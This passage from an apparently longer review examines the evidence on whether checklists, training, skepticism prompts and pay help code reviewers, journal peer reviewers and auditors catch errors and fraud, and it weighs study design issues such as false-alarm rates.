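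Even so, a lower threshold is probably not the full explanation. When Braz and colleagues asked uninstructed reviewers why they had missed the password in the log, the most common reason, mentioned nine times, was that they had been focusing on something other than security. One had been reading for structure and readability. These reviewers overlooked the flaw rather than considering it and rejecting it for lack of evidence.

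Stating the goal also affects people who write code. Braz and colleagues describe experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students had to build a system for storing passwords. None of the students whose task description left out security stored the passwords securely, while twelve of those explicitly asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

An instruction of this kind takes almost no effort to give, but reviewers who concentrate on security may miss other faults. Braz and colleagues couldn't measure this, because they had tried to remove every other problem from the code. The little evidence available is reassuring. The scenario reviewers in the experiment by Porter and colleagues were no worse at finding faults outside their assignment. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which seeing an existing comment about a bug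 did not lead reviewers to look for similar bugs and overlook other kinds. But a comment on one bug is a much weaker prompt than an instruction to review for security, so the effect of a narrow instruction on finding other faults remains largely unknown.

### Red flags in company accounts

Auditors use checklists earlier in their work, when they assess the risk of fraud and plan how closely to test a company's accounts. A red-flag checklist reminds them of warning signs, such as managers whose pay depends on reported profits, or weak controls over who can move money. Many honest companies have some of these signs, so the auditor still has to weigh them together.

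The experiments on these lists are discouraging. In Pincus's 1989 experiment, auditors who used a red-flag questionnaire considered a wider range of warning signs than auditors without one, but they were worse at assessing the risk in a case of real fraud. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools* (Asare and Wright, 2004) reports a similar result from 69 auditors, who assessed a case in which the US securities regulator had taken action over fraud. Auditors given a standard checklist, organised by the risk categories in the American auditing standard of the time, rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it.

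The company had committed fraud, so a lower rating was less accurate. But without an honest company for comparison, we can't tell whether the checklist made auditors worse at distinguishing fraudulent companies from honest ones or only made them less likely to suspect fraud in any company.

Auditors who use a checklist could plausibly give lower ratings without being careless. A standard list covers many warning signs, and even a fraudulent company will show only some of them. An auditor without a list may focus on two alarming facts, while an auditor with a list sees the same two facts among many reassuring answers. If the auditor then roughly averages the answers, the reassuring ones lower the rating.

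Asare and Wright also gave some auditors a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of tests. These auditors designed less effective plans for detecting the fraud than auditors who started without the programme, and they were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. The weaker plans are more direct evidence of harm than the lower risk ratings, because Asare and Wright judged the plans against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

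It is less clear how much damage a low risk rating does. In the same experiment, auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better tests, although they were keener to consult specialists. In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less skeptical in their later work than auditors given no information about the risk. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors* examined 202 real clients of three large firms over two years. Auditors changed their tests or brought in more experienced staff in about 20% of the first year's audits and 31% of the second year's. Assessing risk factors did not change the plan in most audits, so a somewhat lower rating would often have made no difference. A low rating matters most when a higher one would have brought in a specialist.

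Auditors can also structure a fraud-risk judgment by breaking it into parts. Those who trust a company's managers may pay too little attention to the managers' incentives and opportunities to commit fraud. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, tested whether rating attitude, incentive and opportunity separately before giving an overall rating would correct this. The separate ratings made auditors respond more to incentives and opportunities when these suggested a low risk, but not when they suggested a high risk, when extra attention would be more useful for catching fraud.

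Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, defend checklists despite this record, arguing that much of the criticism applies to generic lists whose answers each auditor combines by personal judgment. They recommend adapting lists to the client and using a formal model to combine the answers into a risk rating. If auditors let harmless answers dilute alarming ones, a formula could prevent this by weighting decisive signs heavily and ignoring irrelevant ones.

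Their argument is a reasonable reading of the older studies, but it is a proposal from a literature review, and its two recommended changes don't have equal support. Braz and colleagues found that tailoring the checklist made no clear difference, even when the people who wrote it knew the answers. Formal scoring looks more promising for auditing, where the hard part is combining many weak signs. It would do little for code review, where one broken password method is a fault whatever the rest of the code looks like.

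### Why the lists add so little

The results on code fit the idea that a checklist works mainly by directing attention. If so, it should help people who don't know what to look for and add little for those who do. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, both checklist groups did far better than the group without instructions, and about as well as the group given the instruction but no checklist. In the experiments by Porter and colleagues, the unguided readers also knew what to look for, since they had the classification of faults, and readers with the checklist did no better than they did.

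An experimenter who compares a checklist with no guidance may therefore credit the list with an effect that a single sentence could have produced. The study of COBPeer, the form for checking trial reports, has this problem. To test a checklist fairly, experimenters should tell all participants what kinds of error to find and give the list to only half of them.

Attention explains the auditing results less well. Auditors assessing fraud risk already know that they are looking for fraud, which explains why a list doesn't help them but not why it makes their judgments worse. Completing the list may take the place of thinking about the company. *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017) proposes that filling in a disclosure checklist makes auditors less critical, even though the list contains no information about whether the accounting is acceptable. The weaker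 test plans of auditors given a standard programme also fit this explanation, since a ready-made plan removes the need to ask how this particular fraud might work.

The evidence from code gives this idea only limited support. Reviewers with a security checklist did about as well as those with the instruction alone, so the list doesn't seem to have displaced much thought. The Lucent professionals did worse with a checklist, but there were few of them. The success of perspective-based reading is consistent with the idea, because a reviewer can tick a box without thinking but can't easily write a test for a requirement without understanding it. The danger may also be greater in auditing, because an audit checklist leads to an overall verdict. After finishing it, an auditor may feel that the assessment is complete. A code reviewer who has answered an item about passwords still has the rest of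 the code to read.

About two fifths of the instructed reviewers missed the use of MD5. Lack of knowledge or experience was the most common reason given for missing it, with seven mentions among those who had only the instruction and six among those with a checklist. Inattention and complacency don't explain the misses, because the reviewers knew they were looking for security problems and the name of the method was in the code. One reviewer with a checklist had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice, so this reviewer looked in the right place but failed to recognise the fault.

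People's explanations of their own mistakes are weak evidence, and Braz and colleagues' statistics only partly support this one. Reviewers who dealt with security in their everyday work found the MD5 flaw more often, but the relationship was no longer significant after controlling for other factors. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws, and they read the code before looking at the checklist. We would expect this if knowledge mattered more than the checklist, but two people are too few to establish that it does.

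Reviewers' opinions of the checklist also fit this account. Of the 76 reviewers who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful. Some said it made them recheck the code, and a few said it led them to look up information they lacked. But 15 said they already knew about the problem with MD5, and others admitted to ignoring the list or reading it only after they had finished. The list could help with this flaw only if a reviewer had not already noticed it and either knew enough to recognise it when prompted or was willing to look it up. The sample may have included few such people.

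A checklist can supply missing knowledge if its items are specific enough. A reviewer who believes that MD5 is strong gets no help from a question about whether the encryption is strong enough, but would have learned what was wrong from an item stating that MD5 is broken. Four reviewers complained that the list was not specific enough on this point. However, each such item covers only one fault, which somebody must already have discovered. Laitenberger and colleagues similarly criticize checklists based on past defects, which can lead inspectors to overlook kinds of fault that nobody has recorded before.

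## Does training make reviewers and auditors catch more?

Training could help reviewers catch faults that no checklist describes. For example, a reviewer who understands why randomisation matters may notice an unlisted way of spoiling it. Medical journals have tried to teach reviewers how to appraise research. Audit firms have tried to teach auditors about fraud and also to make them more suspicious in general, and these two approaches may have different effects.

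### One more error out of nine

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the largest trial of reviewer training. The researchers randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. The day-long workshop covered what the editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The package taught the same material through exercises and a CD-ROM.

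The reviewers checked one paper before the training, a second paper two to three months after it, and a third about six months after it. All three were published reports of randomised trials on the organisation of clinical work. The researchers had removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each.

| Average number of major errors found (of nine) | No training | Workshop | Self-teaching package |
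|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1, before training | about 2.6 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Paper 2, two to three months after | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Paper 3, about six months after | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, reviewers given the package found 1.00 more errors than untrained reviewers (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and those who attended the workshop found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). These gains amount to 40% to 50%, but trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review took an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 without, a small difference that could be chance.

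The gain was also small compared with the differences between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, about twice the effect of the training. Some of that spread is luck, since each reviewer checked only one paper, but an editor who could pick out the better reviewers might gain more than one who trained them all.

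Editors have no proven way to pick good reviewers by their backgrounds. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in critical appraisal or statistics predicted the ratings. But Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research that linked long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews, so it is not settled whether trained reviewers do better.

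*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a 2008 analysis of the same trial, examined which errors the reviewers caught. Biased randomisation was the error they found most often in all three papers. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Reviewers were particularly poor at spotting errors in the context of the study. This may be partly because the papers were outside their specialities. Spotting such errors may require knowledge of the field, which a one-day course on methods can't supply, whereas a flaw in the randomisation is visible in the paper itself.

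Reviewers may have noticed some of the errors they didn't report. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some reviewers stopped listing errors once they had enough to justify rejecting the paper. A few traced the original publications. Some of them assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that someone had altered it and searched harder. Random assignment should have spread such reviewers evenly across the three groups, so they affect the number of errors reported more than the differences between groups.

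### Harsher verdicts

Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the package group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. For the third, the figures were 91% for the package group and 74% for the untrained group.

Every paper was bad enough to deserve rejection, so the trial can't show whether training helped reviewers tell bad papers from good ones or only made them readier to reject any paper. The error counts have the same problem, because raters counted the planted errors reviewers found but didn't penalize them for criticizing sound passages. A reviewer who left the workshop thinking that editors want long lists of faults could have scored higher without any new skill.

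A lower threshold is unlikely to account for the whole gain, because the workshop taught methods for finding this kind of error. However, the reviewers were both trained and tested on randomised trials, so the result provides little evidence of how well they would appraise a laboratory experiment or an economic model.

### Did the gain last six months?

On the third paper, the trained groups still found 0.47 and 0.66 more errors than the untrained group, more than half of their earlier advantage. These scores don't support the statement by Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, that the benefit had "disappeared altogether after six months". The trained groups' averages had risen slightly, and the gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more, perhaps from practice on two earlier papers.

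After Schroter and colleagues adjusted for baseline scores and the number of comparisons, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Chance could therefore explain it, but the trial did not show that the effect had disappeared.

A more recent Cochrane review, from 2023, is slightly more favourable. It pooled ten randomised trials of training for journal and grant reviewers, and defined training broadly enough to include reminder e-mails. According to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, only one trial counted errors. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90).

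Those averages closely match the *BMJ* trial's third paper, and so does the number of reviewers, 418. If they come from that paper, Cochrane's figure describes the effect at about six months, and pooling the two trained groups made it distinguishable from zero. But by then almost a third of the original reviewers had dropped out, and those who dropped out early had found fewer errors in the first paper (2.11 compared with 2.67). If training made weak reviewers more likely to leave, it would look more effective than it was. Cochrane rates the evidence as low-certainty, which seems right.

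### Mentors and ratings

The other trials in the Cochrane review did not count errors. Most used ratings of each peer review as a whole, usually by editors, and training had little or no effect on these ratings. This is weaker evidence against training than it seems, because a reviewer could catch another serious error without raising the rating much. In the *BMJ* trial, the package raised the number of errors found by almost half but raised the rating by only 0.29 on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. The scale also gave credit for constructive and well-supported comments.

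Houry and colleagues used such ratings to test mentoring. For four years, they randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to receive either the journal's written guidance alone or the guidance plus a mentor from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. For each of the novice's first three reviews, the mentor received the same manuscript, and the journal asked the novice to discuss it with the mentor by phone or e-mail.

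The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 out of 5, and the 22 others averaged 3.4. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.6. Houry and colleagues consider this narrow enough that the trial is unlikely to have missed an effect, but it includes gains larger than the 0.4 that the *BMJ* team would have considered worthwhile on a similar scale. Mentoring may have had no useful effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one.

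The mentoring was also light. Novices contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times over the three reviews, less than once per manuscript, and the journal let them decide what to discuss. Four people assigned to the mentoring group never made contact.

Houry and colleagues suspect that the more basic problem is a lack of feedback. To learn a complex skill, people need to practise it and find out quickly what they got wrong. A peer reviewer typically hears back long after finishing the review, if at all, and nobody can say which errors the reviewer missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Their journal had earlier tried sending reviewers the editor's scores and brief written comments, but this brought no improvement.

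Courses in critical appraisal outside peer review have had similar results. Houry and colleagues describe a trial in which health practitioners knew more about critical appraisal after a half-day workshop but were no better at appraising a study's methods. A review of journal clubs, where doctors meet to discuss papers, also found gains in statistical knowledge but none in appraisal.

Cochrane's search ended in April 2022, and newer trials that count errors are hard to find. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) says trials in this field are rare partly because journals must agree to randomise their submissions, consent is difficult to obtain, and some scientists dislike having the process tested. Much of the recent work consists of proposals and new courses. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (2023) argues for longer programmes in which reviewers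 practise on test manuscripts with known problems. *Community members' experiences training as medical journal reviewers* (2023) describes a course for lay reviewers with six weekly 90-minute sessions, practice reviews and feedback. This is much closer than a phone call with a mentor to what Houry and colleagues think the skill requires, but a description of a course can't show how many more errors its graduates catch.

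### What counts as a skeptical auditor

Auditing standards require professional skepticism, usually described as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. The US Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2024) urges auditors to keep strengthening it to respond to fraud risk. But Gissel (2018) points out in *Professional Skepticism* that the standards lack a clear and consistent definition of it, so individual auditors may believe they are meeting the requirement when a regulator would disagree.

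Researchers also disagree about what professional skepticism is. In *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, Nolder and Kadous (2018) describe some who treat it as a personality trait and others who call auditors more skeptical if they think misstatements are more likely or demand more evidence before accepting the accounts. The definition affects how a training course is evaluated. If skepticism means rating the risk of fraud higher, any course that raises auditors' ratings will count as a success, even if it makes them suspect honest and dishonest clients equally.

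In a 2009 model, Nelson drew a now common distinction between skeptical judgment and skeptical action. Suppose a company reports a large rise in sales while its spending on deliveries stays flat. An auditor who concludes that some of the sales may be fictitious has made a skeptical judgment. Writing to the supposed customers is a skeptical action. The judgment catches nothing unless the auditor acts on it, and acting on a poor judgment wastes time.

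Whether auditors act on a red flag can depend on who developed the analysis. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment by Brazel and colleagues in which auditors worked with a data analysis that contained a red flag. Of those who had developed the analysis themselves, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's managers, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it from somebody else.

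The usual measure of skepticism as a trait is the Hurtt scale, a questionnaire from 2010. Auditors rate how far they agree with 30 statements about themselves, which cover characteristics such as a questioning mind, a tendency to suspend judgment and the confidence to challenge others. None of the statements are about accounts, and the questionnaire contains no errors for auditors to find.

Scores on skepticism questionnaires sometimes predict performance. A review of research from 2013 to 2015, published by the International Federation of Accountants, cites an experiment by Hurtt and colleagues in which auditors with higher trait skepticism detected inconsistencies in audit files. In another experiment, by Quadackers and colleagues, a measure of presumptive doubt, the tendency to assume that something is wrong, predicted skeptical judgments better than a measure of neutral skepticism. But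 the second result concerns how suspicious the auditors were, and auditors who presume something is wrong will naturally give more suspicious answers.

### Telling auditors their scores

Some international audit firms have used the Hurtt scale in training. Junior auditors fill it in and learn their scores, and those who score low are prompted to be more skeptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, tested the score feedback and the prompt separately.

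Their participants completed the questionnaire and a week later examined two simulated exceptions in accounts receivable, the money customers owe a company. Auditors check these debts by writing to the customers, and an exception is a reply that doesn't match the company's books. The cause may be harmless, such as a payment still in the post, or the company may have invented the sale. Before this task, some participants learned their scores, some received the prompt, some got both and some got neither.

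Together, the score and the prompt increased skeptical actions and made skeptical judgments more accurate. Feedback on the score alone led participants to do more work but did not improve their accuracy, while the prompt alone improved accuracy without adding work. A firm that tested only the combination would have been satisfied with the result and missed this difference.

Recording both outcomes partly served the purpose of a false-alarm rate, because one of the main harms of needless suspicion is extra work that doesn't improve accuracy. The experiment also casts doubt on the scores, because they did not predict how skeptically anyone behaved. The firms may have been telling some auditors they were too trusting when they weren't.

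### Half an hour on fraud

An experiment with 369 experienced auditors appears to offer much stronger support for training. Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2012), in *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?*, describe a simulated audit with 15 planted red flags. Beforehand, 143 of the auditors had attended a session on fraud risk, while the other 226 had learned about the general risks of weak internal controls. The fraud group identified significantly more red flags, although the session took up only 30 minutes of a 64-hour course.

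The result deserves almost no weight because journals have since retracted more than 36 of Hunton's papers for fabricated data and other misconduct, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Bentley University, where Hunton had worked, concluded that all the research from those years "must now be considered suspect", according to a retraction notice quoted by Retraction Watch.

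Hunton's co-authors were often victims of his fabrication. Retraction Watch (2015) reported that Thibodeau and another co-author asked for a different paper to be retracted after the university found compelling evidence that Hunton had fabricated the data without their knowledge. The publisher's abstract of the fraud-training study carries no retraction notice, so reviews may still include the study as ordinary evidence.

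Even with sound data, the study could not show whether training makes auditors better at detecting fraud. It counted the warning signs that auditors identified in a case full of them, and a session on warning signs could raise that count by making auditors list everything that looked slightly odd. Testing for this would require a case without fraud.

### A cue about lying executives

*Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) included honest companies as well as fraudulent ones. Its 31 auditors had an average of 24 years' experience, and most were current or retired partners. For each of four companies, they studied the financial statements and about seven minutes of a conference call in which the chief executive answered analysts' questions. They noted red flags in the transcript and then decided whether the company had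 probably been committing fraud.

The companies came from a pool of ten, five of which had later restated the results discussed in the call, in connection with fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class-action lawsuit. The auditors knew that half the pool was fraudulent.

Half the auditors also read a short cue explaining that people who say something they know is untrue often feel an discomfort called cognitive dissonance, and that signs of it can help expose deception. The cue did not describe what those signs sound like. After each verdict, these auditors rated how much dissonance the executive had felt.

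The cue raised the share of fraudulent companies that auditors identified from 43% to 70%. It also lowered their accuracy on honest companies from 83% to 72%, though Hobson and colleagues report that this drop was not statistically significant. They interpret the cue as helping auditors detect deception, but applying the formulas for discrimination (d') and the reporting threshold (c) to their percentages suggests that its effect was more complicated.

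| | Fraudulent ones flagged | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, no cue | 43% | 17% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Companies, with cue | 70% | 28% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Sentences, no cue | 21% | 16% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sentences, with cue | 32% | 15% | 0.6 | 0.7 |

For whole companies, the clearest change was in the auditors' threshold for calling a company fraudulent. Without the cue, they did so in only 31% of cases, although they knew the true rate was about half. With the cue, they did so in 50%. Discrimination also rose, but each cell had only about 30 judgments, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from −0.6 to 1.3. The rise in false alarms could also be chance, but with so few judgments, the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that there was none.

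Hobson and colleagues anticipated this objection, and their best reply comes from the individual sentences in the fraudulent companies' transcripts. A co-author and teams of students, who did not know which auditors had read the cue, had classified about a quarter of these sentences as related to the fraud. Auditors with the cue flagged more of the fraud-related sentences and no more of the others. This suggests better discrimination, and a general increase in suspicion can't easily explain it. Auditors with the cue also wrote longer descriptions of red flags for fraudulent companies, averaging 361 characters compared with 255 for auditors without it. For honest companies, both groups averaged about 170.

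The evidence for the improvement on fraud-related sentences is fairly weak, however. The p-value was 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which allows for a change in only one direction, and it would be about 0.06 on the more usual two-tailed test.

The materials also favoured the cue. From the eligible companies, Hobson and colleagues chose eight in which an earlier computer analysis had found much more dissonance in the fraudulent executives' voices than in the honest ones', and added two that went against the pattern. Telling auditors to listen for dissonance is bound to work better on these companies than on ordinary frauds, just as a checklist works better when its author already knows where the errors are.

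The same cue did not help students with some audit experience, who identified 47% of the fraudulent companies with it and 50% without it. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in *Experienced auditors better at fraud detection after a simple cue* (Ciciora, 2017). New auditors tend to see fraud where there is none, and over the years they learn not to raise false alarms, partly because they get few rewards for finding fraud. On this account, the cue helps experienced auditors use an ability they have learned to suppress, while students have yet to develop either the ability or the reluctance to use it.

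Hobson and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Lee and Welker that tested training in lie detection. Senior accountants judged interviews with business students playing a client. The accountants were poor at telling lies from truth, and the training did not help.

Other experiments also suggest that prompts work only under certain conditions. The IFAC review describes one by Brazel and colleagues in which auditors were generally insensitive to a red flag. A prompt that helped them identify it worked only if they had already rated the client's fraud risk as high. In another, by Carpenter and Reimers, managers identified fraud risk factors more effectively and chose more relevant tests when the partner in charge had emphasised skepticism, which partners can do on every audit at no extra cost.

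### Reasoning about an anomaly

Auditors often notice that a figure is odd and then accept the wrong explanation for it. In an analytical procedure, an auditor compares the accounts with the figures they would expect and investigates any large difference. If profit margins jump in a year when prices and costs hardly changed, the company may have switched to more profitable products, or it may have left some costs out of the books. An auditor who accepts the first plausible explanation may miss the omitted costs.

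Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015), in *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, taught junior auditors to explain unusual evidence in two stages. In the first, the auditors generated as many explanations as they could without judging them. In the second, they evaluated each explanation and eliminated those that weren't feasible. One group learned both stages, a second learned only the first, and a control group learned neither.

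Auditors trained only to generate explanations produced more and better ones. Those also trained in the second stage, choosing among the explanations, produced still better ones and were more likely to think of the correct explanation and choose it. The second stage matters because having more explanations helps little if the auditor then picks the wrong one.

Of the training experiments with auditors, this one has the outcome closest to finding an error, since there was a right answer and the researchers recorded who reached it. But the auditors were shown an anomaly at the start, so the experiment tested how well they diagnosed a problem, not whether they would have noticed it. It also did not measure false alarms in the usual sense, which would require odd-looking figures with innocent causes.

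Prompts and aids can support similar reasoning without a course. In an experiment by Marley, each of two memory aids helped auditors propose and select the true cause of an unexpected fluctuation. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* reports that auditors identified more relevant fraud risks after a prompt to connect warning signs with what the client's managers were trying to achieve. Auditors can use an aid each time they do the task instead of having to remember a lesson.

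### Suspicion and knowledge

In principle, teaching people to be suspicious and teaching them what errors look like should both lead them to report more errors, but only teaching suspicion should also lead to more false alarms.

Auditors who learned their skepticism scores did more work but were no more accurate. Intelligence analysts who attended a session on recognising AI-generated images got better at telling them from real ones, while their threshold for calling an image AI-generated changed little. Reviewers at the *BMJ* learned what methodological errors look like and found more of them, but they were given no sound papers to review, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

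The prompt that Saiewitz and colleagues tested improved auditors' accuracy even though it only asked them to be more skeptical and taught them nothing about accounts. This is probably because suspicion can lead people to use knowledge they already have. The cue about dissonance helped auditors with decades of experience but not students. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a single instruction to look for security problems greatly increased the number of professional engineers who found the flaws. Those who still missed the outdated password method often said they lacked the knowledge.

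If this is right, prompts work better for experienced checkers who have become complacent or are concentrating on something else, and instruction works better for novices. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing experiments that used different tasks. A direct test would give novices and experts a prompt, a lesson, both or neither, then have them check a mixture of sound and faulty documents.

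There is even less evidence on how long either effect lasts. Of the experiments described here, only the *BMJ* trial tested people again months later. Hobson and colleagues measured the effect of their cue within a session of about two hours. An auditor who hears the cue every year might come to ignore it.

Auditors can also forget about fraud while they are busy with planned tests. *Remembering fraud in the future* describes an attempt to prevent this by having auditors plan in detail when and how they would consider fraud later in their work. Auditors who made these plans were more likely to act effectively against fraud, but only in conditions where they would otherwise have paid it less attention.

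Experience also trains checkers, but researchers disagree about how it affects their skepticism. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* found that junior staff were more skeptical than seniors, which fits Peecher's account that auditors learn not to raise false alarms. The IFAC review, however, concludes that experience generally makes auditors more skeptical. A study by Sargent, cited in the review, may reconcile the two, at least for auditors with low or average trait skepticism. These auditors started out very skeptical, became less so in their middle years, and had returned to their original level by the time they were experienced managers.

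## Does rewarding checkers make them catch more?

Careful checking is tiring, and most checkers earn the same whether they do it well or badly. If they miss errors they would have found by trying harder, an employer may be able to get more effort by paying for it. Open bounties also attract people who would not otherwise have looked, but the experiments here test pay or praise for people who already have the job of checking.

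### A dollar for finding typos

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, recruited 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. For a base payment of 50 cents, each worker proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 common spelling errors. A third of the workers got no bonus, a third got an extra dollar regardless of what they found, and a third got the dollar only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers had found. The researchers also told half of each group that finding at least one error would guarantee the base payment, and there was one in the first few lines.

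Among workers without this guarantee, the conditional and unconditional bonuses each raised the average number of typos found by 1.3. The unconditional bonus's effect is odd, because those workers would have received the dollar anyway. The guarantee lowered the average by 1.5 typos for workers with no bonus and by 1.3 for those with the unconditional bonus.

Ho and colleagues think that fear of rejection explains both results. On Mechanical Turk, an employer can refuse poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating. Workers don't know how good their work has to be, so they try harder when there is more money to lose, and relax once they know that finding one typo is enough. Gratitude for a surprise bonus is a less likely explanation, because in a second experiment, workers who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did about as well as those who expected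 50 cents and then learned of an extra dollar.

The conditional bonus was better value, costing an average of 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one. A five-cent bonus made little difference, but each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. Requiring workers to find 25% of the typos that others had found worked about as well as requiring 75%, but requiring 100% brought no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

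The gains are modest, and the evidence for them is not very strong. An extra 1.3 typos is 6.5% of the 20 planted, and the p-value was 0.042 on a one-sided test. The researchers compared the number of true typos found, and the bonus carried no penalty for false reports. False reports are less of a concern for spelling than for most other errors, because it is usually clear whether a word is misspelled.

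### Tasks where trying harder doesn't help

A bonus can only work on a task where extra effort improves the result. Ho and colleagues call such tasks effort-responsive, and they tested this by offering bonuses on three other tasks.

In one experiment, workers judged whether each of 20 pairs of images was identical. Ten pairs were identical and ten had small differences. Workers who could earn a dollar for getting 80% right did better than every other group, including those who received $1.50 regardless of their score. This is stronger evidence than the typo result that rewards improve checking, because workers who simply reported more differences would have gotten identical pairs wrong.

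The other two tasks were transcription, and bonuses did little for either. Workers copying out handwriting already got 95% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room to improve. Workers transcribing short audio clips of speakers with heavy accents got only 75% right, and none of the three bonus targets raised this, probably because workers had already written down everything they could make out.

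The data on working time fit this account. For each extra minute they spent, workers found 0.42 more typos in proofreading and gave 0.17 more correct answers on the images, but those who spent longer on the transcription tasks did no better. These are only correlations, since careful people may also work slowly. Still, employers can run a small pilot at a flat rate to see whether people who take longer find more errors. If they don't, a bonus will probably be wasted.

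By this reasoning, pay should help most with errors that checkers miss because they never looked properly. It should do little for the engineer in Braz and colleagues' experiment who considered an outdated password method and judged it a good choice. That engineer lacked knowledge that a bonus would not have supplied in the time available.

### What auditors risk by asking

Following up a red flag can count against an auditor, because the work may exceed the time budget, annoy the client and delay other tasks. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2022) uses the term "costly skepticism" for an inquiry that was reasonable at the time, took extra resources and found no misstatement.

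Auditors probably find no misstatement in most inquiries. An earlier version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites a study of 160 samples of accounting records from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement. About a quarter of the auditors in the paper's own experiment had never found a material misstatement (one large enough to matter to investors).

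Supervisors seem to judge these inquiries by their results. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel, Jackson and colleagues kept a staff member's judgments and actions the same and varied what the inquiry found. Supervisors gave a lower rating when it found nothing, a pattern called the outcome effect. According to Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, the effect persisted even when the staff member had kept the supervisor informed and the supervisor had approved the inquiry. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found it again in a replication, also titled *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, and tried to reduce it without success.

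Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute what the effect means. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated how supervisors reacted to the inquiry itself from how they reacted to its result and to the budget overrun. Supervisors rewarded staff who found a misstatement but did not penalise those who found nothing, even if they had gone over budget.

Both groups of researchers agree that auditors get better ratings when they find something than when they find nothing. They disagree on whether an auditor who looks and finds nothing ends up worse off than one who never looked, which is what matters to an auditor deciding whether to look. Auditors' beliefs about this may matter more than the truth, because auditors who expect a penalty will hesitate even under a supervisor who wouldn't impose one.

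### One reward can backfire

If auditors hold back because they fear a bad rating, praising an inquiry that found nothing should encourage them. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this in three experiments.

The first involved 112 auditors, who read a scenario in which they were new to a client and had already questioned its depreciation figures. Their inquiry had found nothing, strained relations with the client and gone over budget. As a reward, half then read that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations". The other half read that it had "met expectations".

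All the auditors then examined the client's sales, which had risen by 9%. The financial figures supported this, but measures such as the number of customer accounts and employees had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%. A company can sell more with fewer customers and staff, but a larger fall looks more suspicious. The auditors decided whether the sales figure needed further investigation.

NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* reports that the rewarded auditors were less likely to act on the red flag. Brazel's explanation is that the reward surprised them, so they felt lucky and decided not to risk another inquiry, which would probably find nothing and which they didn't expect a manager to reward again.

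The second experiment compared 36 professional auditors with 52 graduate students in accounting. The professionals responded as before, but rewarded students became more likely to follow up the red flag. The third experiment used 71 accounting students and told half of them that their supervisor consistently supported this kind of inquiry, which produced a larger increase in skepticism.

### Did they quit while they were ahead?

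The earlier version of the paper gives the detailed results of the first experiment, and they are less clear than the summary suggests.

| Share of auditors who wanted more work | Fall of 1% | Fall of 21% | Fall of 41% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 35% | 50% | 70% | 53% |
| Reward | 45% | 53% | 44% | 47% |

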